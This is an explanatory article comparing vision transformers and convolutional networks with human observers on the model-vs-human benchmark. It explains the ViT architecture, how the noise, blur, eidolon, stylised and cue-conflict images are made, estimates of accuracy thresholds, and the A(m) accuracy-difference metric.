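# Robustness of vision transformers to noise, blur and stylisation compared with human object recognition

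## Vision transformers and the shared recognition test

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that recognises what an image shows by cutting it into small square patches and relating them to one another. It adapts the transformer, a type of network first built to process text. Well-trained vision transformers name the objects in clear photographs very accurately. People do too, and they can still recognise objects through noise, blur and changes of artistic style. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) give the example of a carnival parade, where someone who has never stood in a shower of confetti can still tell what is behind it.

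Engineers and vision scientists both want to know whether vision transformers recognise objects as people do when an image is very noisy or has taken on the style of a painting. Engineers care because cameras outside the laboratory produce imperfect images, and vision scientists care because they use these networks as models of human perception. A network could match people's accuracy at each noise level, or it could also make mistakes on the same individual images. To test for either kind of match, people and networks must answer the same question about the same images. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues built such a test, the model-vs-human benchmark, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021).

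### From patches to class scores

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, developed at Google. One of the paper's standard models is ViT-B/16, where B stands for "base" and 16 is the width and height of each image patch in pixels. Its usual input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

The network cuts this image into a grid of 14 × 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 768 numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by a matrix of learned weights, a step called linear projection, to produce a vector that represents the patch from then on. In ViT-B/16 this vector also has 768 entries, while in the larger ViT-L/16 it has 1,024.

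The vector does not yet record where in the image the patch lay, so the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that is specific to one place in the grid and the same for every image. Before training, these embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, patches that are close together have similar embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column. The network also adds an extra vector, the class token, to the start of the sequence. This token does not correspond to any patch and serves to collect the information used for the final answer.

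The resulting 197 vectors pass through 12 layers. Each layer has two steps: self-attention, which moves information between the vectors, and a small two-stage network that processes every vector separately. The formula for self-attention is

SA(z) = softmax(q kᵀ / √d) v

The table z has 197 rows, one for each vector. Multiplying z by three learned matrices gives three tables, q (the queries), k (the keys) and v (the values), whose rows have d entries each; in ViT-B/16, d is 64. The superscript T means that the rows of k become columns, so q kᵀ is a table of 197 × 197 numbers. The number in row i and column j measures how well the query of patch i matches the key of patch j. Dividing by √d keeps these numbers from growing as d increases. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each number and divides by the row's total, which gives positive weights that add up to one in each row.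 Multiplying the weights by v gives, for each patch, a weighted average of the values of all the patches and the class token. A patch showing a dog's ear could therefore receive much of its information from the patch showing the snout and very little from the sky.

Each layer of ViT-B/16 performs this calculation 12 times in parallel, in "heads" that each have their own learned matrices. The network joins the heads' outputs, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the vectors that entered the step, so each layer revises the vectors rather than replacing them. After the last layer, the network uses only the class token's vector, converting its 768 entries into 1,000 scores, one for each category in the standard ImageNet collection. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The network has about 86 million learned weights.

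A convolutional network (CNN), the older standard for image recognition, slides small learned filters over the image, layer after layer. Each filter is applied everywhere, so a pattern that moves across the image produces the same response in its new place. Because the filters are small, the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after several layers. These properties are built into a CNN. A vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its training images, but it can combine information from opposite corners of the image in its first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in the lowest layers of trained models did spread their weights over most of the image, while others stayed close to the patch being processed, much as an early convolutional filter would.

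### Pretraining and the training sets

Training sets all the weights described above. An algorithm adjusts them step by step until the network gives the right answers on a large set of example images. Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large general collection of images, and fine-tuning is a shorter second round on the task of interest. To fine-tune a ViT, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace the layer that produces the class scores with a new one that has one output for each category in the new task, then train the network further.

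Two of the collections are versions of ImageNet, a database of photographs sorted by category. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training images, which the literature on robustness often rounds to one million. ImageNet-21K has about 14 million images in some 21,000 categories and, as *How to train your ViT?* (2021) notes, includes ImageNet-1K. Web-scale sets have hundreds of millions or even billions of images gathered from the web. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with text, was trained on 400 million images. ViT-22B, the largest model in the published rankings of *modelvshuman*, the software that accompanies the benchmark, was trained on four billion images.

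The performance of vision transformers depends heavily on the amount of training data. In the 2020 experiments, CNNs did better than vision transformers when both were pretrained only on ImageNet-1K, and the large ViT did worse than the base model. With ImageNet-21K, the two sizes of ViT performed about equally. The large one showed its full advantage only with JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 303 million images. Knowing a model's architecture is therefore of little use without also knowing its training data. The ViT-B/16 models that *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) evaluates include some trained on ImageNet-1K alone and others pretrained on ImageNet-21K, OpenAI's CLIP data or LAION-2B, an open set of about two billion captioned images from the web.

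Training data also determines what counts as a hard test. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, a network can score well by relying on regularities that happen to hold in both. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images still have a correct category, but their statistics differ from those of the training images. A photograph of a chair under heavy noise, for example, still shows a chair. It is fairly clear which images are OOD for models trained on ImageNet, and Geirhos and colleagues designed their image sets with such models in mind. It is less clear for web-scale models, because nobody can easily say what hundreds of millions of web images contain. According to the 2021 paper, CLIP's training data probably did not include many of the more artificial distortions, but probably did include more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than ImageNet does.

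### The model-vs-human benchmark

The task is a forced choice between 16 everyday categories. Five are animals (dog, cat, bird, elephant and bear), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and six are household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). Every category has the same number of images, so blind guessing gives an accuracy of 1 in 16, or 6.25%.

The benchmark closely follows a procedure from the 2018 study. In a darkened room, an observer looks at a small square in the middle of the screen for 300 milliseconds. The image then appears for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random noise for another 200. The observer then has 1,500 milliseconds to click on one of 16 icons. The short display and the mask are there to limit feedback processing in the brain, since the networks in the comparison process an image in a single forward pass. Observers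 had 320 practice trials with feedback on undistorted pictures that did not reappear in the experiment. During the experiment, they learned only their overall score after each block of 80 trials.

There are 17 sets of images. Five apply a single manipulation, and the other twelve compare two or more conditions.

| Image sets | Conditions | Observers per set | Trials per observer |
|---|---|---|---|
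| Uniform noise; reduced contrast; blur (low-pass filter); fine detail only (high-pass filter); three "eidolon" sets, which scramble the image locally | 8 | 4 | 1,280 |
| Phase noise, which shifts the wave patterns that make up an image | 7 | 4 | 1,120 |
| Rotation | 4 | 4 | 1,280 |
| Colour or greyscale | 2 | 4 | 1,280 |
| True or opposite colours; original or equalised power spectrum (the balance of coarse and fine detail) | 2 | 4 | 1,120 |
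| Sketches | 1 | 7 | 800 |
| Stylised images | 1 | 5 | 800 |
| Edge drawings; silhouettes | 1 | 10 | 160 |
| Cue-conflict images, with the shape of one category and the texture of another | 1 | 10 | 1,280 |

Three of the twelve sets have only two conditions, an original and an altered version, although researchers often describe all twelve as graded. Only the other nine can show how accuracy changes across levels. The 17 experiments total 90 observers and 85,120 trials.

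Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues took the photographs used in the twelve sets from the training images of ImageNet-1K, and the 2021 benchmark reuses them in a slightly smaller crop. A network trained on ImageNet has therefore had the undistorted originals among its training examples. This may give it an advantage over the human observers, even though the distortions are new to it.

#### Turning 1,000 classes into 16

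People cannot choose between 1,000 categories in a second and a half, and few know the names of a hundred dog breeds, so the network's output has to be converted instead. WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things, links 227 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the 16 categories. German shepherd, for instance, goes to dog. The procedure ignores the remaining classes, averages the probabilities of the classes within each category, and takes the category with the highest average as the network's answer.

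Averaging matters most for badly degraded images. Suppose a network cannot identify anything in a picture and gives each of the 1,000 classes the same probability, 0.001. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so adding the probabilities would give dog over 0.1 and a category with three classes only 0.003, and dog would be chosen without any evidence for it. Averaging gives all 16 categories the same score. The main text of the 2018 study describes adding the probabilities. The appendix to *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* uses Bayes' rule to argue for averaging, which yields the probabilities the network would give if all 16 categories were equally likely beforehand, as they are in the test. The team could instead have trained a new output layer for the 16 categories, but decided against it because every such training run involves choices that might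 favour one model over another.

#### Why the observers share their images

In 2018 each observer saw a separate random selection of photographs, which was enough to measure accuracy but not to compare individual errors. If a person and a network each get 80 out of 100 images right, they may have failed on the same 20 images or on 20 different ones, and nobody can tell which unless both were tested on the same 100. Several people also need to see the same images, because agreement between people is the standard for judging agreement between a person and a network. Geirhos and colleagues therefore reran all twelve experiments in 2021 with identical images for every observer. For the edge drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, they could use suitable answers from earlier work.

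Each set has only four observers, compared with hundreds in online studies, because it follows the small-N design, a tradition in perception research. This design collects so many answers from each person that every observer is effectively a separate experiment. In a set with eight levels, one person gives 160 answers at each level, ten for every category. In the laboratory, experimenters can also control conditions that online studies leave to chance. They can time the display to the millisecond and calibrate the monitor. Without calibration, a picture at 3% contrast might look quite different from one screen to another. They also fix the viewing distance and test each person's eyesight, and nobody is doing something else at the same time.

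The benchmark provides little information about how much people differ from one another. The observers in the 2018 experiments were all students between 19 and 28 years old, and four people cannot represent the range of human eyesight, age and experience. This is a modest problem when comparing average accuracy where people and networks are far apart, but a bigger one when the difference is only a few percentage points.

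#### Scoring and the choice of models

The overall scores weight the 17 sets equally and exclude some conditions. They leave out the easiest level of each graded set, because it hardly tests robustness, and any level at which people are right less than 20% of the time, because errors made by guessing are uninformative. For uniform noise, this removes the noise-free images and the two strongest of the eight levels.

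Geirhos and colleagues ran the test on 52 networks in 2021. Some networks matched or exceeded human accuracy, but people and networks still clearly differed in which images they got wrong. Five of the 52 were plain vision transformers, and CLIP contained another. The paper lists three of the five (small, base and large) as trained only on ImageNet-1K and the other two (base and large) as pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

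There is some reason to doubt the ImageNet-1K label. The three models came from timm, a public library of pretrained image networks. Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (base-sized model)* describes a ViT-B/16, with weights also obtained through timm, that was pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. *In or Out?* (2023) lists ImageNet-21K pretraining for the timm model with the exact name the benchmark uses, though in a later version of the library. The evidence for the large model is weaker. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports that early versions of timm distributed Google's original ViT-L/16 weights, but this does not establish what data they were trained on. These sources do not prove which files the benchmark loaded in 2021. But if the base model was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the benchmark's two base transformers differ much less in their training than the labels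 "1M" and "14M" suggest, and comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of data.

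## How noise, blur and stylisation change an image

A greyscale photograph is stored as a grid of numbers, which can run from 0 for black to 1 for white. A distortion is a rule for changing those numbers. Geirhos and colleagues published the rules for twelve of the benchmark's 17 image sets in 2018. Every image in these twelve sets is greyscale, except those used to study colour. After discarding small pictures and any that were unusually bright or dark, they had a pool of 213,555 ImageNet photographs to start from. People's eyes adapt to the average brightness of the screen, so a very dark picture might be hard for them to recognise for reasons unrelated to the distortion.

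### Contrast and uniform noise

Contrast reduction moves every pixel towards mid-grey. If c is the contrast level written as a fraction, the rule is

new value = c × old value + (1 − c)/2

On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), reducing contrast to 30% changes black to 0.35 and white to 0.65, while mid-grey stays at 0.5. The contrast set has levels of 100, 50, 30, 15, 10, 5, 3 and 1%. Nothing moves or blurs, and anyone with the exact pixel values could undo the change by stretching those values back to the full range. The permanent damage comes from rounding, because an ordinary image file has 256 shades of grey and at 1% contrast the whole photograph must fit into about four of them. File compression also does some harm. When three observers repeated the 2018 contrast experiment with losslessly stored images instead of JPEG files, their accuracy was 2.68 percentage points higher on average.

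To make uniform noise images, Geirhos and colleagues convert the photograph to greyscale, reduce its contrast to 30% using the same contrast rule, and then add a random number to each pixel. They draw each number independently from the range −w to w, with all values equally likely. The width w is the degradation level, and its eight settings are 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9. Images at w = 0 have no added noise, but they are still greyscale and at 30% contrast.

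Because the lower contrast keeps pixels between 0.35 and 0.65, the noise cannot push them off the 0–1 scale as long as w is 0.35 or less. At the two strongest levels, some pixels do leave the scale, and the procedure clips them by setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This affects 17.2% of pixels at w = 0.6 and 44.4% at w = 0.9. At w = 0.9, the noise covers a range of 1.8 and the scale a range of only 1, so 0.8/1.8 of the results fall outside the scale, whatever the pixel's original value.

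Clipping also makes the noise non-uniform. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the recipe, argued that this did not affect its conclusions because the three CNNs it tested were already at chance accuracy at w = 0.35. That argument would not apply to a better network that still recognises objects at w = 0.6. The benchmark's overall scores avoid the problem because they leave out both clipped levels.

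The width gives the largest change that the noise can make to a pixel. Its standard deviation gives a typical change and is easier to compare with the contrast of the picture. Each value between −w and w has a probability density of 1/(2w), and the mean is zero, so the variance is the average of the squared values:

variance = (1/2w) × ∫ x² dx, from −w to w, = (1/2w) × (2w³/3) = w²/3

The standard deviation is the square root of this, w/√3. For w = 0.35 it is 0.35/1.732, or about 0.20 on the 0–1 scale.

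The picture underneath is much weaker. At 30% contrast, its lightest and darkest pixels differ by at most 0.30, so the standard deviation of its pixel values cannot exceed 0.15. It reaches that limit only if the original image was half pure black and half pure white. A photograph with a standard deviation of 0.25 at full contrast would have one of 0.075 at 30% contrast. Noise with w = 0.35 has about 2.7 times that standard deviation and about seven times the variance, which is the measure engineers usually use for the signal-to-noise ratio.

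| Noise width w | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise relative to the example photograph | Pixels clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.017 | 0.23 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.38 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.77 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.115 | 1.5 | none |
| 0.35 | 0.202 | 2.7 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.346 before clipping | 4.6 | 17.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.520 before clipping | 6.9 | 44.4% |

An object can remain visible under noise stronger than its own contrast because the noise at neighbouring pixels is unrelated and tends to cancel out. Averaging over a block of 10 × 10 pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation tenfold, from 0.20 to 0.02. Large light and dark areas therefore survive quite well, but averaging does not help with fur and thin lines, which change too quickly from one pixel to the next.

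Salt-and-pepper noise, which the 2018 study used only with networks, sets a random share of the pixels to pure black or pure white instead.

### Blur and high-pass filtering

Spatial frequency is how many times brightness rises and falls over a given distance. Fifty thin stripes across an image have a higher spatial frequency than two broad ones. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the difference between the dark body and the bright grass is mostly low-frequency, while the hairs of the coat are high-frequency. The Fourier transform separates these frequencies by rewriting the image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a frequency, a direction, an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its light and dark bands lie).

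In photographs, amplitude typically falls in proportion to 1/frequency, so coarse structure accounts for most of the contrast. Uniform noise has roughly the same strength at every frequency, so it masks fine detail first.

Blurring is a form of low-pass filtering, which lets low frequencies through and weakens high ones. Geirhos and colleagues used a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation σ, measured in pixels, sets the degradation level. The 2018 paper mentions eight levels but lists only seven values of σ: 0 (the unblurred image), 1, 3, 7, 10, 15 and 40.

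Blurring reduces the contrast of stripes that repeat every P pixels to a fraction exp(−2π²σ²/P²) of the original. With σ = 3, stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep about 6% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 32 pixels keep 84%. With σ = 10, the wider stripes keep only 15%. As σ increases, texture disappears first, then smaller parts such as ears or wheels, until only a few soft patches of light and dark are left. At σ = 40, the filter reaches 160 pixels in every direction, in an image 224 pixels wide. The procedure fills the space beyond the edges with average grey, so the strongest blur also mixes in grey from outside the picture.

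High-pass filtering keeps the fine detail that blurring removes. It subtracts a blurred copy from the original image, then adds a constant to restore the average brightness. The result looks like faint outlines and fine texture on a grey background, without the broad areas of light and shade.

Unlike with blur, a smaller σ makes the task harder, because the less blurred the subtracted copy is, the more of the image it removes. The levels are the original image followed by σ = 3, 1.5, 1, 0.7, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.4. At σ = 3, stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep 94% of their contrast and those that repeat every 32 pixels keep 16%. At σ = 1, they keep 27% and 2%. Even fairly fine detail is therefore faint at σ = 1, and the hardest images are close to plain grey. A poor result on the hardest images could reflect trouble with low contrast as much as a need for coarse structure.

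### Phase noise and eidolon distortions

Phase noise shifts the light and dark bands of each wave in an image without changing the wave's strength. Geirhos and colleagues shift each wave by a random angle between −w and w, where w goes from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 30. Edges form where many waves change from dark to light together, so shifting the waves separately breaks edges up. A shifted wave's overlap with its original position is the cosine of the angle, which averages sin(w)/w over the range, with w in radians. This average is 0.83 at 60 degrees, 0.64 at 90, 0.41 at 120 and zero at 180. At 180 degrees the positions are completely random, so the image keeps its original amount of coarse and fine structure in each direction but has no recognisable layout.

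The power-equalised images keep each photograph's phases but replace its amplitudes with the average over all the test images. This changes only the balance between coarse and fine detail and leaves the edges largely in place.

Eidolon distortions displace pixels according to a random field, which disrupts local structure but keeps the overall mix of light and dark pixels about the same (Mahncke, Eicke-Kanani and colleagues, 2025, *The visibility of Eidolon distortions in things and stuff*). The full algorithm, described in *Flexibility of emerging face categorization at different levels of abstraction*, splits the image into layers from coarse to fine, displaces the contents of each layer and puts the layers back together.

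Three settings control the result. Reach sets how far things move, and the benchmark uses it as the degradation level, doubling it from 1 to 128. Grain sets whether the displacement varies over short or long distances, and Geirhos and colleagues kept it at a medium value of 10. Coherence sets how closely the displacements of the different layers agree, and it distinguishes the three eidolon sets. In the first set coherence is 1, so fine detail moves with the coarse shape beneath it and small pieces of the picture stay intact even when the whole is scrambled. In the third set coherence is 0, so the layers move independently and a dog's fur may end up beside the dark patch that was its body. The second set uses 0.3, which the researchers judged by eye to be about midway between the other two.

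Two of the remaining sets remove very little information from the image. Rotation turns it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and loses none. The opposite-colour conversion reverses the colours but keeps the brightness of each point, based on measurements of the laboratory monitor and of how the eye's colour receptors respond to light.

### Stylised and cue-conflict images

Texture means a pattern whose statistics are much the same throughout, such as fur or a crowd of bottles seen from above. Silhouettes remove it by filling the whole object with black. Edge drawings keep only the lines that an edge-detection program finds in a slightly blurred greyscale copy, and sketches have little texture to begin with. All three look very different from photographs, so a network may fail on them simply because its training images had no large areas of blank white. Stylised images instead fill the picture with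 new texture.

The benchmark takes its stylised images from a stylised version of the whole of ImageNet, which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They gave each photograph the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. They used a three-stage method from Huang and Belongie (2017), *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*.

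1. The first layers of a trained CNN process both the photograph and the painting. The output is a set of channels, each a map of how strongly one learned feature is present at each place in the image.
2. For each channel, the method calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ over all places, once for the photograph x and once for the painting y. It then rescales the photograph's values so that they have the painting's mean and standard deviation: new value = σ(y) × (x − μ(x))/σ(x) + μ(y).
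3. A second network, trained for the purpose, turns the adjusted channels back into an image.

Suppose one channel responds to a certain kind of brushstroke, and its values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the photograph, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the painting. A place with a value of 3 in the photograph is one standard deviation above the mean, so its value becomes 7, which is one standard deviation above the painting's mean. Brushstrokes of this kind become common everywhere, but the places that had the highest values still do, so the photograph keeps its layout while its surface changes.

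There is good evidence that stylisation removes an image's original texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained a CNN that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show much of an object's shape. On ordinary ImageNet, the correct class was among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time. When they trained and tested it on stylised images, this fell to 10.0%, while a standard CNN that could combine information across the whole image reached 79.0%. Stylisation also changes the colours, depending on the painting, and the researchers suspected that brushstrokes added too much high-frequency detail.

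Huang and Belongie's method lets the user adjust the strength of the style, but all the benchmark's stylised images use a strength of 1.0, which applies the painting's statistics in full. The set therefore gives one accuracy figure for each person or network and cannot show how accuracy falls as the style gets stronger. Measuring this would require new images at intermediate strengths and new human answers to them.

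Cue-conflict images also come from style transfer, but the style source is the texture of another category. The best-known example has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A painting's brushwork is irrelevant to what the object is, so a stylised cat still has one correct answer, whereas elephant skin is evidence for another of the 16 possible answers. Answering "elephant" therefore shows that texture outweighed shape, while a wrong answer to a stylised image shows only that recognition failed.

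To make these images, Geirhos and colleagues used 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. The animal textures were mostly skin or fur. Objects such as bottles have no comparable surface, so their texture pictures showed many of them side by side. All four CNNs in the study had recognised every source picture, so a network's answer to a combined image could not be explained by a failure to recognise one of the originals.

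The cue-conflict images combine an object picture with a texture picture, using the slower technique from *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015). It starts from an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce two differences at once. The first is the difference between the new image and the object picture in the responses of a CNN layer at each location. The second is the difference between the new image and the texture picture in how strongly each pair of the CNN's filters responds together. This second measure is totalled over the whole image, so it records that two features tend to occur together but not where. The researchers used a different technique from the one behind the stylised images so that a network trained on stylised ImageNet could not do well on the cue-conflict test just by getting used to one program's quirks.

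The cue-conflict set has 1,280 images, five for every combination of a shape category and a texture category. The analysis of shape against texture excludes the 80 images in which the two categories are the same, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture. Observers were told that there was no right or wrong answer and were asked for their subjective impression. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise as anything, because the program paired the pictures at random and some pairs combined poorly.

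## How accuracy falls as degradation increases

Accuracy is high on clear images and falls towards 6.25%, the score expected from guessing, as degradation increases. A network can differ from people in its threshold, the degradation level at which accuracy falls to 50%, and in how steeply accuracy falls around that level. It may also differ in which distortions reduce its accuracy most. For example, a network could do better than people on noisy images and worse on blurred ones, but have the same average accuracy.

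Researchers published enough accuracy values for the CNNs of 2017 to estimate thresholds and slopes, but for vision transformers they have mostly published averages and plots, which are more useful for identifying hard distortions than for locating a threshold.

### Finding a threshold between two levels

An experiment tests only a few levels, and accuracy is rarely exactly 50% at any of them. In their 2017 study, Geirhos and colleagues drew a straight line between the two tested levels on either side of 50% and took the point where the line crosses it. If accuracy is a₁ at the milder level x₁ and a₂ at the stronger level x₂, then

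threshold = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) × (a₁ − 50)/(a₁ − a₂)

VGG-16, a CNN from 2014, recognised 89.91% of the images without noise and 44.02% at a noise width of 0.1. If its accuracy fell linearly between these levels, its threshold, the width at which accuracy reaches 50%, would be about 0.087. This is a rough estimate, because the experiment also included widths of 0.03 and 0.05, for which the paper gives no exact accuracies.

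People were right 75.13% of the time at a width of 0.1 and 45.6% at 0.35, which gives

0.1 + 0.25 × (75.13 − 50)/(75.13 − 45.6) ≈ 0.31

Here too there was a level in between, at 0.2, but it makes little difference, because any accuracy from 55% to 75% at that level would put people's threshold between 0.28 and 0.33. Sampling error matters even less, at about 0.015 in noise width on this part of the curve. Five observers gave 160 answers each per level, or 800 in all, so the standard error of their average near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5/800), about 1.8 percentage points. Differences between observers add some uncertainty, but hardly enough to close the gap between 0.31 and 0.087.

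A threshold also depends on accuracy on noise-free images. AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, recognised only 70.00% of these images, so it could lose 20 points before reaching 50%, while VGG-16 could lose 40. A low threshold may therefore come from weak recognition of clear images as well as from sensitivity to noise. Starting accuracy cannot explain people's advantage over VGG-16, however, because people started lower, at 80.50%.

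### People and CNNs in 2017 and 2018

The third network in the 2017 study was GoogLeNet, another CNN from 2014. Geirhos and colleagues also looked for noise widths at which each network came within five percentage points of a given human accuracy, and tested extra noise levels where needed.

| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at width 0.1 | Width for about 46% accuracy | Width for about 17% accuracy |
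|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.50% | 75.13% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 89.91% | 44.02% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.70% | 34.02% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | 70.00% | 19.29% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The noise that reduced people to about 46% accuracy was 3.5 times as wide as the noise that did so for VGG-16, and almost six times as wide as for AlexNet. Variance grows with the square of the width, so the noise variance was about 12 and 34 times as large.

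Whether the networks' accuracy also fell more steeply than people's depends on whether one measures the absolute or the proportional increase in noise. To go from 46% to 17%, people needed an extra 0.25 of noise width and VGG-16 only 0.09, so VGG-16's curve is nearly three times as steep on a linear axis. In proportion, though, the noise width grew by a factor of 1.7 for people and AlexNet and 1.9 for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same space, all four curves are therefore about equally steep over this range and differ mainly in position. The ratios are approximate, because the accuracies do not match exactly and clipping weakened the noise that people saw at 0.60. Still, they suggest that the early CNNs broke down at much lower noise levels than people did, but in a fairly similar way.

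The same networks handled low contrast much better. On full-contrast greyscale images, people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all scored between about 91% and 94%, and AlexNet scored 84%. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people, but VGG-16 did not. At 1% contrast, VGG-16 was still right 17.5% of the time, while people and the other two networks were at chance. VGG-16 scored 8.82 percentage points higher on average with losslessly stored images than with JPEG files, and it beat people at 3% and 1% contrast only with the lossless images.

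With eidolon distortions at full coherence, where fine detail moves together with the coarse shape, people and networks had similar S-shaped accuracy curves that met at both ends. The gap was widest at a reach of 8, where people scored 75.3% and the three networks averaged 38.3%.

In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to all twelve sets. They kept GoogLeNet and replaced the oldest networks with VGG-19 and ResNet-152. People and networks were about equally accurate on greyscale and opposite-colour images. People had a small advantage for low contrast, phase noise and equalised power spectra. Their advantage was larger for uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and all three eidolon sets.

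#### Different behaviour at the same low accuracy

Where accuracy was lowest, people and networks scored similarly but gave very different answers. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.32% of the images and GoogLeNet for 85.71%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.50%. People still used all 16 categories. Always answering "bottle" gives an accuracy of 6.25%, the same as guessing at random.

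Geirhos and colleagues used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly the answers were spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers that went to category i. Equal use of all 16 categories gives 4 bits, and a single repeated answer gives 0. AlexNet and GoogLeNet were close to 0 bits at widths of 0.6 and above. The preferred category changed with the network and the distortion, and it did not simply follow how common the categories were in the training images. In the 2018 experiments, ResNet-152 answered almost only "bottle" under strong uniform noise, but "dog" or "bird" under phase noise.

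One possible fix is to draw the network's answers at random according to its probabilities, after making those probabilities slightly more even. The 2018 paper found that this spread the answers but greatly reduced accuracy.

### Vision transformers in the 2021 ranking

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* ranks its 52 networks by accuracy averaged over the 17 image sets. The paper shows the human average only as a bar in a chart, ranked between CLIP, which scored 70.8%, and ViT-L (14M), the large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which scored 73.3%. ViT-L (14M) therefore beat the average person by at most 2.5 percentage points. ViT-S, the small model, scored 57.9% and came 24th.

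The paper's conclusion that vision transformers trained on one million images are already better than standard CNNs holds for ViT-B (65.8%) and ViT-L (70.6%), but not for ViT-S. The best standard CNN, DenseNet-201, scored 62.1%, and ViT-S also came just behind ResNet-152, at 58.4%. The models differed in size and training as well as architecture, and it is somewhat uncertain which of them were trained only on ImageNet-1K, so the ranking is weak evidence about transformers in general.

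These averages include sketches, silhouettes and other sets without graded levels of degradation. They also hide how accuracy changes from level to level, because a model that is far more accurate than people at mild levels and far less accurate at strong ones can have the same average as they do.

### The accuracy difference A(m)

To measure how closely a model follows human accuracy, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* compares the two condition by condition. A condition is one level of one distortion. For a model m, the accuracy difference is

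A(m) = (1/|D|) Σ_d (1/|H_d|) Σ_h (1/|C_d|) Σ_c (acc_{d,c}(h) − acc_{d,c}(m))²

Here D is the collection of image sets, H_d is the group of people who saw set d, and C_d is the list of conditions in that set. Bars around a symbol mean the number of items in it. The score is the squared gap in accuracy between the model and one person in one condition, averaged over conditions, then people, then image sets. A score of zero means the model had the same accuracy as every person in every condition.

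Squaring removes the sign, so a model loses as much for being ten points better than people as for being ten points worse. The following invented example has one distortion at three levels, and all the observers have the same accuracy:

| | Mild | Medium | Strong | Average accuracy | A(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 60% | 40% | 58.3% | – |
| Model always 10 points better | 85% | 70% | 50% | 68.3% | 0.010 |
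| Model always 10 points worse | 65% | 50% | 30% | 48.3% | 0.010 |
| Model with a steeper curve | 95% | 60% | 20% | 58.3% | 0.027 |

The model with the steeper curve matches the human average exactly but has the worst score of the three, because its curve falls differently from the human one. Squaring the gaps also makes one large gap add more to the score than several small ones with the same total. A 40-point gap in one of two conditions adds twice as much as a 20-point gap in both.

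The square root of A(m) gives a typical gap in percentage points. The table lists this gap for some of the real models, using the paper's labels for the amount of training data.

| Model | Average accuracy | A(m) | Typical gap from an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student, a CNN (300M) | 82.9% | 0.040 | 20 points |
| ViT-L (14M) | 73.3% | 0.035 | 19 points |
| CLIP, with a ViT-B (400M) | 70.8% | 0.023 | 15 points |
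| ViT-L (1M) | 70.6% | 0.033 | 18 points |
| BiT-M ResNet-50x3, a CNN (14M) | 67.9% | 0.040 | 20 points |
| ViT-B (14M) | 66.9% | 0.049 | 22 points |
| ViT-B (1M) | 65.8% | 0.044 | 21 points |
| ViT-S (1M) | 57.9% | 0.066 | 26 points |
| ResNet-50, a CNN (1M) | 55.9% | 0.087 | 29 points |

Noisy Student is 15 percentage points more accurate than BiT-M ResNet-50x3 but has the same A(m). The 14M versions of ViT-B and ViT-L are slightly more accurate than the 1M versions but slightly further from human performance.

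ViT-L (14M)'s average accuracy is within 2.5 points of people's, yet in a single condition it typically differs from an observer by 19 points. Part of that gap exists because people differ from one another, and no model can match them all at once. But the accuracy difference between observers was lower than CLIP's 0.023, and only about half of the squared difference between two observers carries over into a model's score. Disagreement among people can therefore account for at most a third of ViT-L (14M)'s accuracy difference of 0.035. Most of the rest must come from the model being well above people in some conditions and well below them in others, which means its accuracy did not fall as theirs did.

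### Which distortions are hard

The 2021 paper plots accuracy at every level for the twelve sets adapted from the 2018 study, with separate symbols for vision transformers, CNNs and people. It does not print the values, and its text gives no 50% threshold for any vision transformer. It divides the image sets into those on which models were more accurate than people and those on which people were still more accurate.

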